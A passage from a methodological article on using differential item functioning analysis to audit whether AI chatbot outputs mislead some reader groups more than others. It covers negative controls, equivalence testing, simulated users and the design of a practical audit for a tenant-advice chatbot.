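If that happens less than 5% of the time, the real result is significant. In the simulations, this kept the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, however much the groups overlapped. To deal with the second problem, the model in step 1 includes the DIF by income, so the artificial data show how much DIF by race would appear even if race had no effect of its own.

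This works only if the researcher has correctly identified which trait causes the DIF. When both traits cause it, the estimated effect of the first trait includes some of the second's, and the model is likely to miss the rest. An and Kim therefore recommend choosing the trait in an analysis plan before seeing the results.

For a study of AI outputs, it is simpler to put both traits and their interaction into one logistic regression, which estimates each effect while holding the other constant. An and Kim mention this option but keep to Mantel-Haenszel because testers use it so widely. Even with regression, the estimates for both traits will be very uncertain if nearly all the novices are second-language readers, and the solution is to recruit more first-language novices. The bootstrap is still useful for correcting the p-values of several overlapping comparisons.

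The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. In an example from Ren and colleagues, three genders and five racial categories make 15 groups. Their model treats the groups' deviations as random, much as a mixed model does with outputs, so it doesn't need a separate test for each group. In simulations it detected uniform intersectional DIF well but non-uniform DIF less well. Two traits with two levels each make only four groups, which is too few to estimate how much groups vary, so an ordinary interaction term is more sensible in that case.

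### Why a null result doesn't show equal treatment

Suppose a company tests its lease chatbot on 30 first-language and 30 second-language readers and finds no significant DIF. If the true DIF were 0.63, a study this small would miss it about four times in five. *The Decision to Verify* had about 100 readers for each wrong answer. If half of them had been second-language readers, the study would still have had only about 28% power to detect DIF of that size.

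The ETS categories make this mistake easy, because they count any DIF that isn't statistically significant as negligible. With 60 readers, even an odds ratio of 3 would usually count as negligible. The rule does little harm when thousands of people take an exam, but a company could exploit it by keeping its audit small.

Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, point out that non-significant tests, however many there are, can't establish that a whole questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups. They favour equivalence testing, in which the researcher names the largest tolerable difference and then tries to show that the real one is smaller.

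In the usual procedure, the researcher states a margin in advance, say 0.43 in log-odds, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −0.43 and 0.43, the study supports the claim that any difference is within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

In the lease study, the 90% interval for excess DIF runs from about −0.07 to 0.81. Its upper end is far above 0.43, so the study doesn't show equivalence.

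Showing equivalence takes a large sample. With a margin of 0.43, 80% power requires about 2,000 readers in each condition if the true excess DIF is exactly zero, and about 5,200 if it is 0.2, which is closer to the edge of the margin.

The margin is the easiest part to abuse, because even a conventional value can allow a difference that matters. At 0.43 in log-odds, the ETS limit for negligible DIF, an output that misleads 25% of first-language readers misleads 34% of comparable second-language readers. Few people would call that equal treatment if the output were about drug doses. A margin of three percentage points would be easier to defend, but it corresponds to about 0.15 in log-odds and would need more than 15,000 readers in each condition. For most single outputs, a claim of equal treatment would take too many readers to prove, and reporting the interval is an honest alternative.

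### When the sample is very large

A company that could test 200,000 of its users would find even trivial DIF statistically significant. The smallest significant DIF would be about 0.02 in log-odds, the difference between misleading 25% of one group and 25.4% of the other. Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, warn that any DIF, however small, becomes significant in a large enough sample. They estimate that only 1.6% of DIF studies report how large the DIF is. The true share is probably higher, because their rough Google Scholar search found more than two million DIF publications, most of which must be about something else.

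Reporting an effect size doesn't help if the measure is poor. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) compared the common measures in simulations. They found that some underestimate DIF, depend heavily on the study's design or disagree about which category an item belongs in. They propose revised category limits that would make the methods agree. Their work covers yes-or-no items and two groups, as in the lease study.

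In a large sample, errors in the matching become significant, as do trivial differences. Calderón, Rodríguez and Cervantes (2026), in *Differential item functioning analysis in large scale assessments*, studied a Colombian school-leaving exam that about 40,000 students take on one date and 1,500 on another, with the smaller group scoring higher on average. In their simulations, the false alarm rate depended on the sample sizes, how unequal they were, and the gap in ability between the groups. Requiring a minimum size of DIF as well as significance reduced false alarms, with little loss of power because the samples were so large.

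The same requirement suits a large study of AI users, as long as the minimum is larger than the likely error in matching. In the earlier example with 20 unassisted questions, an unreliable score alone produced false DIF of 0.20. Among 200,000 users, that would be about 19 standard errors from zero, so it would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

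## Checking whether a flagged output really misleads one group more

Before rewriting a flagged output, researchers should find out whether the flag is genuine and what caused it. Chance, unreliable matching and the way people took part in the study can all produce a flag when the output is harmless. The easiest checks reuse data the study has already collected, but the most convincing one needs a new experiment.

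### Running the analysis where no DIF can exist

A negative control is an analysis of data in which the effect can't exist, so anything it finds is a false alarm. In the lease study, the researcher can randomly split the 300 first-language readers who saw the chatbot's reply into two groups of 150 and treat one as the second-language group. Over many such splits, a sound method should flag the item in about 5% of them. If it flags the item in 12% of them, the p-value of the original result is too low.

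Zeinfeld and colleagues ran this check in their 2026 comparison of students and chatbots. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test, and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. The analysis used about ten students for every chatbot response and matched students and chatbots on their scores on the rest of the test.

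The Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 46 of the 62 questions. Logistic regression flagged 20, partly because it used a stricter effect-size threshold, an increase in R² of at least 0.035. Zeinfeld and colleagues then built 50 null datasets for each test by replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students, and reran both methods. Their published counts give the following false-alarm totals.

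| Test | Method | False flags | Overall rate | Highest rate for one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Mantel-Haenszel | 28 of 1,100 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Chemistry | Logistic regression | 31 to 40 of 1,100 | About 3% | Between 16% and 22% |
| Entrance exam | Mantel-Haenszel | 67 of 2,000 | 3.4% | 10% |
| Entrance exam | Logistic regression | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 0% |

On the chemistry test, logistic regression produced at least as many false flags as Mantel-Haenszel. The totals for that test therefore don't support Zeinfeld and colleagues' conclusion that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to use alone and that regression is far more stable. Mantel-Haenszel's overall false-flag rate stayed below 5% on both tests. Three questions reached 10%, but with only 50 runs, about six of the 62 would do so by chance if every question had a true rate of 5%. A researcher who wants to judge a single question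 should use about 1,000 runs.

About four-fifths of regression's false flags came from three chemistry questions, numbers 5, 9 and 10. These questions discriminated poorly: students who did well on the rest of the test were hardly more likely to get them right. Their correlations with the rest of the test were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, and Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend analysing only questions with a correlation of at least 0.20. But more than 90% of students answered these questions correctly, which limits how high the correlations could be. Only six chemistry questions were that easy, and regression falsely flagged all six at least twice. Easy questions also need weaker evidence to pass the R² limit, but that effect seems too small to explain false-flag rates above 16%, so the cause of these flags isn't settled.

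An AI output that misleads very few people is the counterpart of an easy question, and it needs its own negative control. The 0.20 rule is less suitable for AI outputs. If an output misleads knowledgeable and ignorant readers equally often, its correlation with the unassisted score would be near zero, but an audit should not discard it for that reason.

A negative control also can't reveal a result with the wrong sign. Both methods flagged the same 20 questions in the Weizmann Institute data, but the published tables give opposite directions for all 20. On chemistry question 6, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot responses were correct, yet the Mantel-Haenszel table lists the question as favouring chatbots. The two groups had similar overall scores, so somebody probably read the odds ratio backwards. A negative control can't expose this error because its groups don't really differ, so there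 is no correct direction to compare with the result. To catch it, the researcher can change 30 of the fake focal group's answers on one item to "yes", then check that the analysis flags the item against that group.

The fake groups should resemble the real ones as closely as possible. Twenty attempts by one chatbot vary much less than attempts by 20 students, but the null datasets contained only attempts by different students, so they couldn't show whether the chatbot's repetition produced false flags. A milder version of this problem arises when a study recruits its second-language readers from a few language schools, because readers from the same school may be alike.

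Random halves also have the same average ability, so they can't reveal false DIF caused by an unreliable matching score. To check for that, the researcher can fill the fake focal group mostly with first-language readers who did badly on the separate knowledge test. If the item shows DIF between two groups of first-language readers with equal unassisted scores, the matching is probably the cause.

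### Ruling out other explanations

A flag that passes the negative control may still reflect differences in how the two groups took the test rather than in how they understood the output.

Guessing distorts DIF most when an output misleads few people. Suppose 10% of first-language readers and 30% of second-language readers pick one of four options at random, and the output misleads 5% of the remaining readers in each group. Then 7% of first-language readers and 11% of second-language readers appear misled, and guessing alone produces a DIF of 0.50. If the output misled 20% of the readers who didn't guess, the same guessing would produce a DIF of only 0.06. Guessers also choose the other wrong options, so if one group makes more of every kind of error, guessing may explain the DIF.

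Skipped questions can hide DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues counted a skipped question as wrong, as exams usually do. In a study that compares misled responses with all others, a skip counts as resisting the output. Suppose a fifth of the second-language readers in the lease example skip the question and the rest behave as before. The share of the group giving the misled response then falls from 40% to 32%, and DIF falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The researcher should report how often each group skipped and repeat the analysis without the skips.

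A flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly, and those who read English slowly gain more by skimming. Offering a random half of the readers a bonus for each right answer is a better check for this than adjusting for reading time, which would remove some of the effect under study because difficult wording also slows people down. If DIF is smaller among readers offered the bonus, carelessness explains part of it. That part may still occur in daily life, since people skim chatbot answers too, but someone whose lease depends on the answer probably behaves more like a reader offered a bonus.

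Translation tools change what people read. A browser that translates the page may turn "barring" into a clear word, which hides the DIF, or into a wrong one, so the study measures the translation instead of the original output. The researcher should ask afterwards whether participants used a translation tool, and analyze the results with and without those who did. Dropping them would make the study less realistic, because many real users translate.

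Some participants may not be answering for themselves. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a comparison of human and AI responses in website tests, recommends adding open questions to detect fake and careless participants, but warns that real people can also give sparse answers or fail to explain themselves. A second-language reader who writes three words about a lease may be genuine, so a filter based on writing quality could remove the group the study is about.

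Groups can also differ in the devices they use. Duolingo, the language-learning company, checks whether screen size affects answers to the picture questions in its English test. If more second-language readers used phones, more of them might miss a warning at the bottom of a long reply because they had to scroll to see it.

The question may also measure a second trait, such as which date format a reader uses. Suppose it asks whether Dana can leave on 3/4 after giving notice on 1 March. An American would read the date as 4 March, while someone who grew up with day-first dates would read it as 3 April, when the month's notice has passed. The resulting DIF would come from the date format, not the chatbot's reply. The control condition should reveal this, because day-first readers would answer "yes" more often even without seeing the output.

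*On the Complex Sources of Differential Item Functioning* (2025) points out that the same item can have DIF by several characteristics at once. Duolingo therefore compares age groups within each gender and genders within each age group. If most second-language readers in the lease study are under 30, the researcher should at least compare those under 30 with first-language readers under 30.

### What expert readers can find

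After ruling out simpler explanations, someone has to read the output and work out what in it misleads people. Experts are useful for suggesting a cause, but they can find a plausible one for almost anything.

The two chemistry experts in the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues had a table showing which questions favoured chatbots and which favoured students. They concluded that chatbots did well on questions with formal rules and badly on diagrams, long calculations and subtle wording. One question, for example, depended on seeing why it mattered that gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions". These explanations are reasonable, but the experts already knew which group each question favoured when they explained why. They also saw no detailed comparison with unflagged questions, as Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge, and some of those may have had equally subtle wording.

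A fairer test would be to mix the flagged output with nine unflagged ones and ask the experts which would mislead second-language readers, and why. If they choose the flagged one for the same reason, the explanation is more credible. Some of the experts should be second-language readers. It also helps to ask a few people who gave the misled response what they thought the sentence meant.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), the largest attempt to find the causes of DIF in text, suggests why this is difficult. Maeda and Lu trained a language model on 42,180 American school exam questions in English and mathematics to predict each question's DIF from its text for eight pairs of groups. They then used a second method to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction.

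The predictions explained the most variation in DIF for girls compared with boys (32%, an R² of 0.32) and the least for Native American compared with White students (4%). The 4% figure means little because the DIF estimates for that pair were mostly noise. The result for English learners is more informative because only about a sixth of the variation in their DIF was measurement error. Their DIF varied more than any other group's, yet the text explained just 8% of that variation.

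One reason may be that Maeda and Lu had to leave out pictures, tables and reading passages, and the missing passages affected 37% of the questions. Test writers had also already removed obvious problems. An audit of raw chatbot answers might find causes that are easier to spot.

Many of the words the method picked out were part of what the exam was meant to test. For instance, "summarize" and "narrator" favoured girls, and "growth" and "decay" favoured boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls are better at writing than boys with the same total score. If so, writing questions would show DIF even if nothing is wrong with them, because they are a minority of the exam. Among English learners, "round" and "mean" were linked to worse results. Both words have everyday meanings that could confuse a learner, but they also name mathematical topics, so we can't tell from the list whether the vocabulary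 or the mathematics was the obstacle.

These links are correlations. Maeda and Lu give the example of the phrase "read the following story". Deleting it would not help if one group is better at reading stories. Similarly, deleting a suspicious word from a chatbot's answer may not help if the difference between groups has another cause.

In *Automated item evaluation*, a later study of 52,759 questions, Maeda and Lu (2026) trained a model to tell questions that test developers had rejected from those they had accepted. It caught 64% of all rejected questions but only 27% of those rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. Since it also wrongly flagged 19% of accepted questions, it was hardly better than chance at finding unfair ones. The system wrote its critiques with a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters), and today's best models might do better.

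Human reviewers also miss problems. On the Duolingo English Test, reviewers checked both human-written and AI-written questions for fairness before use. Both sets still showed DIF, in similar amounts overall, although the amounts differed for some groups of test takers. Passing a review is therefore weak evidence that an output works equally well for everyone. The reviews may still have reduced DIF, but nobody measured how much there would have been without them.

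It's hard to know what to do when experts find nothing wrong with a flagged output. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* supports approving exam questions with slight or moderate DIF if reviewers can't find a cause. That makes sense for an exam with many questions, where some flags are false alarms and one bad question does little damage. For a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, it would be safer to test the output again on new readers.

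### Changing the suspected cause

If experts suspect that a particular feature of the output causes the DIF, the researcher can change it and see whether the DIF shrinks. The feature might be an idiom, a hedge, a technical term or the position of a warning. The researcher randomly assigns each reader in both groups to see the old or the new version, then asks everyone the same question.

Suppose we suspect that the word "barring" makes the lease reply more misleading for one group. The new version uses "unless you have a fixed-term clause" instead, and nothing else changes. In these invented results, all 3,200 readers have the same unassisted score.

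| Version | First-language, misled | Second-language, misled | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barring" | 200 of 800 (25%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.69 |
| "unless" | 144 of 800 (18%) | 176 of 800 (22%) | 0.25 |

The DIF falls by 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77. Excess DIF falls by the same amount, because both versions use the same question and the question's DIF cancels out, so this comparison doesn't need a control condition. A control would help explain the remaining DIF of 0.25. If the question alone had DIF of 0.26, as in the earlier example, the new version would have no excess DIF left.

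If "unless" had instead halved the odds of a misled response in both groups, about 14% of first-language readers and 25% of second-language readers would still be misled. The company should adopt the new wording because it would help both groups. But the DIF would still be 0.69, so "barring" would not be the reason for the gap between the groups.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than the original flag, which came from comparing people who differ in many ways besides language, including schooling, age and how long they have lived in the country. The experiment randomly assigns each person a version to read, so the second-language readers of the two versions are similar. Guessing, phone use and errors in the matching score should affect both versions about equally and largely cancel out. The researcher also named the cause in advance and tested it on new people, which makes a chance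 result less likely.

Testing the original and rewritten outputs at the same time is essential because a high estimate is often partly luck. In the earlier example, the output's estimated excess DIF was 1.2, but the true value was probably near 0.79. If a developer rewrote that output and tested only the new version, its excess DIF would seem to fall by about a third even if the rewrite had no effect.

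That problem complicates the most encouraging evidence from exams. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) describes 37 questions that had shown DIF between their Hebrew and Russian versions. Translators suggested causes, such as a harder word or an unfamiliar topic, and a panel revised the questions accordingly. DIF fell in 27 questions (significantly in 12) and rose in eight (significantly in two). Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean, but 12 significant falls and only two significant rises suggest that the panel often identified a real cause. The eight rises are a good reason to test a rewrite before publishing it.

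Small edits usually make no difference. In *Editorial Changes and Item Performance*, Stoffel, Raymond and colleagues (2014) randomly gave medical students the original or an edited version of 65 exam questions. The edits included replacing "extremities" with "limbs" and "Wilson's disease" with "Wilson disease". About 480 people saw each version, and almost nothing changed. Among those who had learned English as a second language, two of the 65 questions changed significantly in difficulty, fewer than the three or so expected by chance.

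These edits weren't attempts to repair DIF, and people who can study medicine in English are unlikely to have trouble with "extremities". With only about 150 second-language readers per version, the study could also have missed changes of several percentage points. Stoffel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which replacing medical terms with everyday words did affect results, with effects that depended on people's native language. A rewrite probably has to change something readers misunderstand to make a difference.

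A developer who suspects two features can test four versions: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both. This shows what each change does and whether they work better together. The developer can also run the test in reverse by adding "barring" to a harmless output. If DIF then appears, that is very strong evidence that the word causes it.

### Can simulated users replace people?

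So far, language models have been poor substitutes for people in this kind of work, although simulating a second-language reader with one costs a fraction of a cent and an experiment with 3,200 readers is expensive.

The most direct test is in *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered a depression questionnaire while posing as people from different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF between simulated men and women, but the patterns differed from those in human data. Anyone who had used the models to find faulty questions would have revised the wrong ones. However, the questionnaire asks about feelings, so the study doesn't test whether models can imitate someone who misreads an AI's answer.

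Models tend to exaggerate the differences between groups when they play people with particular backgrounds. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to an American survey and an international one. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. On the international survey, in up to 41% of cases the models produced a difference between groups that didn't exist among real people. Larger models were no better. A DIF study with simulated readers could therefore easily find that second-language readers struggle with an output that real ones understand well.

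Simulated novices have the opposite fault, because they know too much. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that models told to act as weak, average or strong students did not consistently perform at those levels. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 got 99% of answers right whichever persona it was given. More capable models may make this problem worse. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5.4, an advanced model, tended to underestimate how hard reading and writing questions were for people.

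This knowledge also protects models from being misled. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models detailed information about real individuals and tested whether the resulting "digital twins" made the same errors of judgement. One task uses an arbitrary number to influence people's guesses about how many African countries there are. The number had almost no effect on the models, and three of them gave the correct figure, 54, at least 93% of the time. Most of the models reproduced only five to seven of 16 known human effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, so better imitation may be possible. But a model with prior knowledge that a fixed-term lease can't end early is unreliable for predicting who will believe that it can.

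Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with simulated users. The agent's success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The match was also poor for Indian participants aged 18 to 34. Of the failures examined, users caused 62% when they were real people and 40% when they were simulated. A DIF study needs to measure users' misunderstandings, and the simulation left many of them out.

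A newer test, from October 2026, comes closest to measuring reliance on AI answers. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce an experiment called Rel-A.I. with language models in place of its 50 human participants. For questions from five subjects, the participants had chosen whether to rely on an AI or look the answer up, as the bilingual people did in the study by Rathi and colleagues. In the main comparison, the best model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

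Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with new people by about 3.5. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading systems might do better. The experiment also compared subjects, not groups of readers, and comparing groups is probably harder for a simulation.

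Simulated users may still help at an earlier stage. The system in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) creates 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and shows researchers how each one interpreted a question, before any humans answer it. A model might point out that "barring" could be read as "including", and the researcher can then test that reading on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) considers such exploratory use less risky than treating simulated answers as evidence. *What Would GPT Click*, however, predicts the same errors when researchers ask a model whether people will understand a question. The risk seems acceptable if the model only adds suggestions, but it isn't acceptable if a researcher drops an output from the study because the simulated readers understood it.

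Using simulated answers as evidence would require checking them against human answers to similar outputs, for each group. Some conditions may improve the match. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from human ones unless the models started with realistic views. A DIF study could do the equivalent by giving each simulated reader a real person's unassisted answers. AIR, an American research institute, is now studying whether models reproduce the measurement bias found in real groups, but has not reported results. Simulated readers can't be calibrated until somebody has measured which AI outputs mislead which people.

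## Using the method in an audit of a deployed system

A deployed system produces far more replies than anyone could test properly, so an auditor has to decide whether a DIF analysis is worth running and on which outputs.

### When DIF is worth its cost

In the simplest audit, the auditor shows an output to people from both groups and compares the share of each group it misleads. In the worked example, the lease reply misled 50.3% of second-language readers and 27.0% of first-language readers. At the first-language rate, it would have misled 70 fewer of the 300 second-language readers. The 14-point gap between readers matched on unassisted scores accounts for 42 of these, and the other 28 reflect the second-language readers' lower unassisted scores.

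An audit should report both figures, because all 70 people could end up owing rent. If a company reported only the 42, it would leave out people who were misled because they knew less about leases, the very people an advice chatbot is meant to help. The split also helps in choosing a remedy, since replacing "barring" might help the 42, while the 28 probably need an explanation of what a fixed-term lease is.

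A plain comparison needs only about 300 readers for 80% power to detect a gap between rates of 25% and 40%, and they don't have to answer any unassisted questions. Measuring excess DIF can take thousands of readers, so it is worth doing only if the result could change what somebody does. The result wouldn't matter if a chatbot gave a dangerous drug dose, for example, because the company should correct that the same day, whoever it misleads.

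DIF is most useful when a company has many suspect outputs and can't fix them all at once. If second-language readers know less about leases, a plain comparison of the groups will show a gap on nearly every output, including the clearly worded ones. Matching readers on knowledge picks out the outputs where the gap is wider than the difference in knowledge would predict. It also tests the common excuse that one group does worse only because its members are less skilled.

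### From a thousand replies to six

The audit below has two stages, a cheap screen of many outputs and a full randomised test of a few. The example is a chatbot that advises tenants in 200,000 conversations a month, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Outputs | People | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a sample from the logs | 1,000 | 1 analyst | 20 |
| Label errors and risky explanations | 1,000 | 4 reviewers | 120 |
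| Write questions about the outputs | 50 | 2 writers | 40 |
| Screen the outputs | 50 | 120 readers | 120 |
| Pilot the unassisted questions | None | 400 readers | 130 |
| Run the full test | 6 | 3,900 readers | 2,600 |
| Analyse and report | 6 | 2 analysts | 80 |

The analyst draws 700 replies at random and 300 from conversations in which the user complained or asked the same thing again. The second set contains more errors, but the analyst can estimate how common an error is only from the random set. If 14 of the 700 contain the same mistake, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.3%. If each conversation has one reply, the mistake would affect between 2,400 and 6,600 conversations a month.

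Reviewers then label replies that are false, and replies that are true but easy to misread. If they find 40 worth screening, for example, the auditor should add ten that the reviewers judged harmless, because reviewers miss some problems. If one of those ten misleads many readers, the reviewers need to recheck the sample for that kind of problem.

In the screen, each reader sees 25 of the 50 outputs, so 30 readers in each group see each output. That is too few to measure a difference between groups, since a 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. It is enough to distinguish an output that misleads 12 of 30 people from one that misleads only one. The auditor should therefore choose the six finalists by how often they mislead either group, how serious the error is and how many users see it.

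The full test needs new readers, half from each group, because some of the items selected in the screen will have looked bad partly by chance. Each person first answers 25 questions without assistance. They then answer the six test questions, two after a misleading output, two after a correct one and two with no output. Each person also sees six correct replies on other topics, so that misleading replies stay in the minority.

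Under the assumptions of the lease example, an audit with 3,900 readers has 80% power to detect excess DIF of 0.63 in any one output, after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. If the question alone favours neither group, an output with that much excess DIF would, for example, mislead 25% of one group and about 38% of the other.

Dropping the correct-output condition would reduce the number to 2,600. An auditor who already suspects one habit of wording can instead pool 20 outputs that share it. As calculated earlier, about 450 readers might then be enough to detect an average excess DIF of 0.37.

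### Why logs alone rarely suffice

The main reason for a company to pay 3,900 participants, even if it has millions of stored conversations, is that an auditor can seldom tell from a log whether anyone was misled. When a tenant asks about their own lease, for example, whether the answer is right may depend on a contract the auditor has never seen. The auditor also can't learn much from the tenant closing the window, since satisfied and misled users both do that.

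A deployed system's logs don't show how users score without the AI's help, so auditors have no suitable measure for matching users across groups. Users also get different replies, so auditors have to choose the outputs in advance and show everyone the same ones.

A company auditing its deployed system usually doesn't know which users are reading in a second language. It could guess from how people write, but wrong guesses would distort the measured gap between the groups. Suppose the groups are equally large, an output misleads 25% of one and 40% of the other, and the company misclassifies a random fifth of each. The measured rates would be 28% and 37%, so the gap would appear to be 9 points instead of 15. Guesses based on spelling mistakes could instead exaggerate the gap, because they would pick out the second-language users who find English hardest.

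Self-selection is harder to correct. People who struggle with English may use the chatbot in another language or ask a relative instead, so the users who remain in the English logs are more fluent. Someone who gave notice because of a false answer may never come back to complain.

Logs are still useful for finding outputs to test and counting how many people see them. If several users ask "what does barring mean?", the word may be confusing others too. The company can also randomly give half its users a reply with "barring" and the other half the same reply with "unless", then compare how many ask a follow-up question. Random assignment prevents users from selecting themselves into either version. But a follow-up question may come from a careful reader, so fewer questions don't necessarily mean that fewer people were misled.

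### Asking users inside the product

A short comprehension check gives better evidence of what real users believe. After explaining the rule on fixed-term leases, the chatbot could ask, "If your lease runs until June, can you leave in March?" It would give the right answer as soon as the user replied. The company should attach such checks only to replies it believes are true and would have shown anyway. The check then adds little risk and may catch a misunderstanding before it costs someone money.

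Many users will skip the question, and few would answer 25 questions without assistance before getting help with a lease. These checks can therefore support a simple comparison among users willing to answer, but not a DIF analysis.

Deliberately showing live users a false reply is very hard to justify, because they may act on it before a correction reaches them. Auditors should instead test false outputs on paid volunteers who answer questions about an invented tenant such as Dana. If reviewers find a false reply in the logs, the company should correct the product at once and tell the people who received it. The auditor can still test the original reply on volunteers.

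Volunteers should know before they start that some of the AI answers are wrong. But this warning makes them warier than ordinary users and probably lowers the share who are misled. If one group takes it more seriously than the other, it will also change the DIF. Telling volunteers only afterwards is more realistic, but it is a form of deception that an ethics committee should approve first.

Debriefing matters more than usual in this kind of study, partly because the people most likely to misread an output are also the most likely to misread the correction. The 3,900 readers would see 7,800 misleading outputs in total. If a third of those misled the reader, a debriefing that failed one time in ten would leave 260 false beliefs uncorrected.

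The debriefing should therefore put each false statement next to the true one, in plain English or the reader's first language, and then ask the question again. Anyone who still gets it wrong needs a second explanation. The auditor should report the results of this final check for each group.

### Language data, small groups and new models

The auditor needs to know each volunteer's first language, how well they read English and how much schooling they had. First language can reveal ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. An outside auditor can collect these details with consent, store them separately from names and give the company only the finished tables. The company then does not need to record a first language for every account.

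This arrangement avoids much of a current dispute about consumer law. In May 2026 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, argued that protecting consumers by category of vulnerability could conflict with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. The objection has some force against a company that labels all its users, but much less against a study of consenting volunteers.

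The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposed EU regulation, takes a similar approach in two places. Its rules on personalised advertising and pricing would not require traders to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Small groups raise a different privacy problem. If 40 Somali speakers take part and the report breaks down their results by three score bands, two levels of schooling and two kinds of response, the average cell contains about three people, and a colleague might recognise one of them. The auditor can merge categories or withhold cells with fewer than ten people, but a merged category of "other languages" may hide a problem that affects speakers of only one language. For a group this small, the auditor will probably learn more from ten interviews about what the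 reply seems to mean than from a DIF estimate.

Results also go out of date when the company changes its model or the model's instructions. An estimate for the sentence with "barring" still describes that sentence, but the new model may never write it. After each change, the auditor can put the 1,000 logged questions to the new system and have reviewers label the replies. This repeats only about 140 of the roughly 3,100 hours in the schedule. The old finding probably still applies if 12% of replies still use uncommon wording for the main exception, but it hardly matters if that share has fallen to 1%. The auditor will need a new test for any new kinds of error.

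### Fixing the rules for action in advance

The audit plan should state in advance which results will lead to which action. Otherwise, the company could decide what counts as a serious problem after seeing the results, and choose a definition that lets it do nothing. Three invented outputs show why the size of the DIF isn't enough to decide what action to take.

| Reply about | Cost of a false belief | Second-language readers a month | Matched gap | Extra people misled a month |
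|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a lease early | Several months' rent | 3,000 | 14 points | 420 |
| Returning a deposit form | A small late fee | 20,000 | 3 points | 600 |
| A carbon monoxide alarm | Possibly death | 200 | 10 points | 20 |

The company should correct the alarm reply first, even though the lease reply has the largest gap and the deposit reply misleads the most extra people. For life-threatening errors, a sensible rule would ignore DIF and require a correction whenever the reply might mislead more than, say, one reader in a hundred in either group. For errors that cost a lot of money, the company might promise a rewrite if the matched gap exceeds 5 points or the reply misleads more than 100 extra people a month. Errors about small fees could wait until the next scheduled revision. These limits are value judgements, so the people who bear the risk should have a say in them.

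The plan also needs a rule for inconclusive results, which will be common. If the remedy is to replace one word with a plainer one, the company should test the new wording for side effects and adopt it without waiting for more certainty, but it is reasonable to collect more data before retraining a model.

Finally, the company should have to show that its remedy reduces misled responses. Training users instead of changing the product may make them better at judging their own performance without making them less likely to be misled. One of the experiments that Liu reanalysed gave people a tutorial before a second set of logic problems. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the average self-assessment error fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but the tutorial had no detectable effect on how often people reached the right answer after wrong AI advice (p = 0.705).

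### Inspecting the design instead

Design inspection is a much cheaper way to look for group differences. The people who build a product go through it step by step and ask where an imagined user would get stuck. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2026), Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues describe how three product teams did this with a method called GenderMag. The products were a display that explained a game-playing AI, a frost warning tool for vineyards and a prototype for planning irrigation.

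All three teams imagined the same user, "Abi", who avoids risk, lacks confidence with computers and likes full information before acting. At each step they asked whether Abi would take the intended action and know that it had worked. They counted a "no" or "maybe" as an AI inclusivity bug, a fault that disadvantages some users more than others, if they tied it to both the AI's information and one of Abi's traits.

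In eight sessions, the teams found 83 such bugs and fixed 47. The most common kind, with 27 cases, was information that Abi would struggle to interpret. In another 12 cases, Abi wouldn't know what to do next. On the frost chart, for example, one label referred to the temperature that kills 10% of the crop while the user was working with the 50% threshold. The teams hadn't noticed any of these kinds of bug before, and many needed little more than a legend or a clearer label.

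It is less clear how many of the 83 bugs would trouble real users, because the teams judged which people a bug would affect by thinking about Abi, without data from users. One session produced three bugs and another produced 25, so the count depends heavily on the product and perhaps on who takes part.

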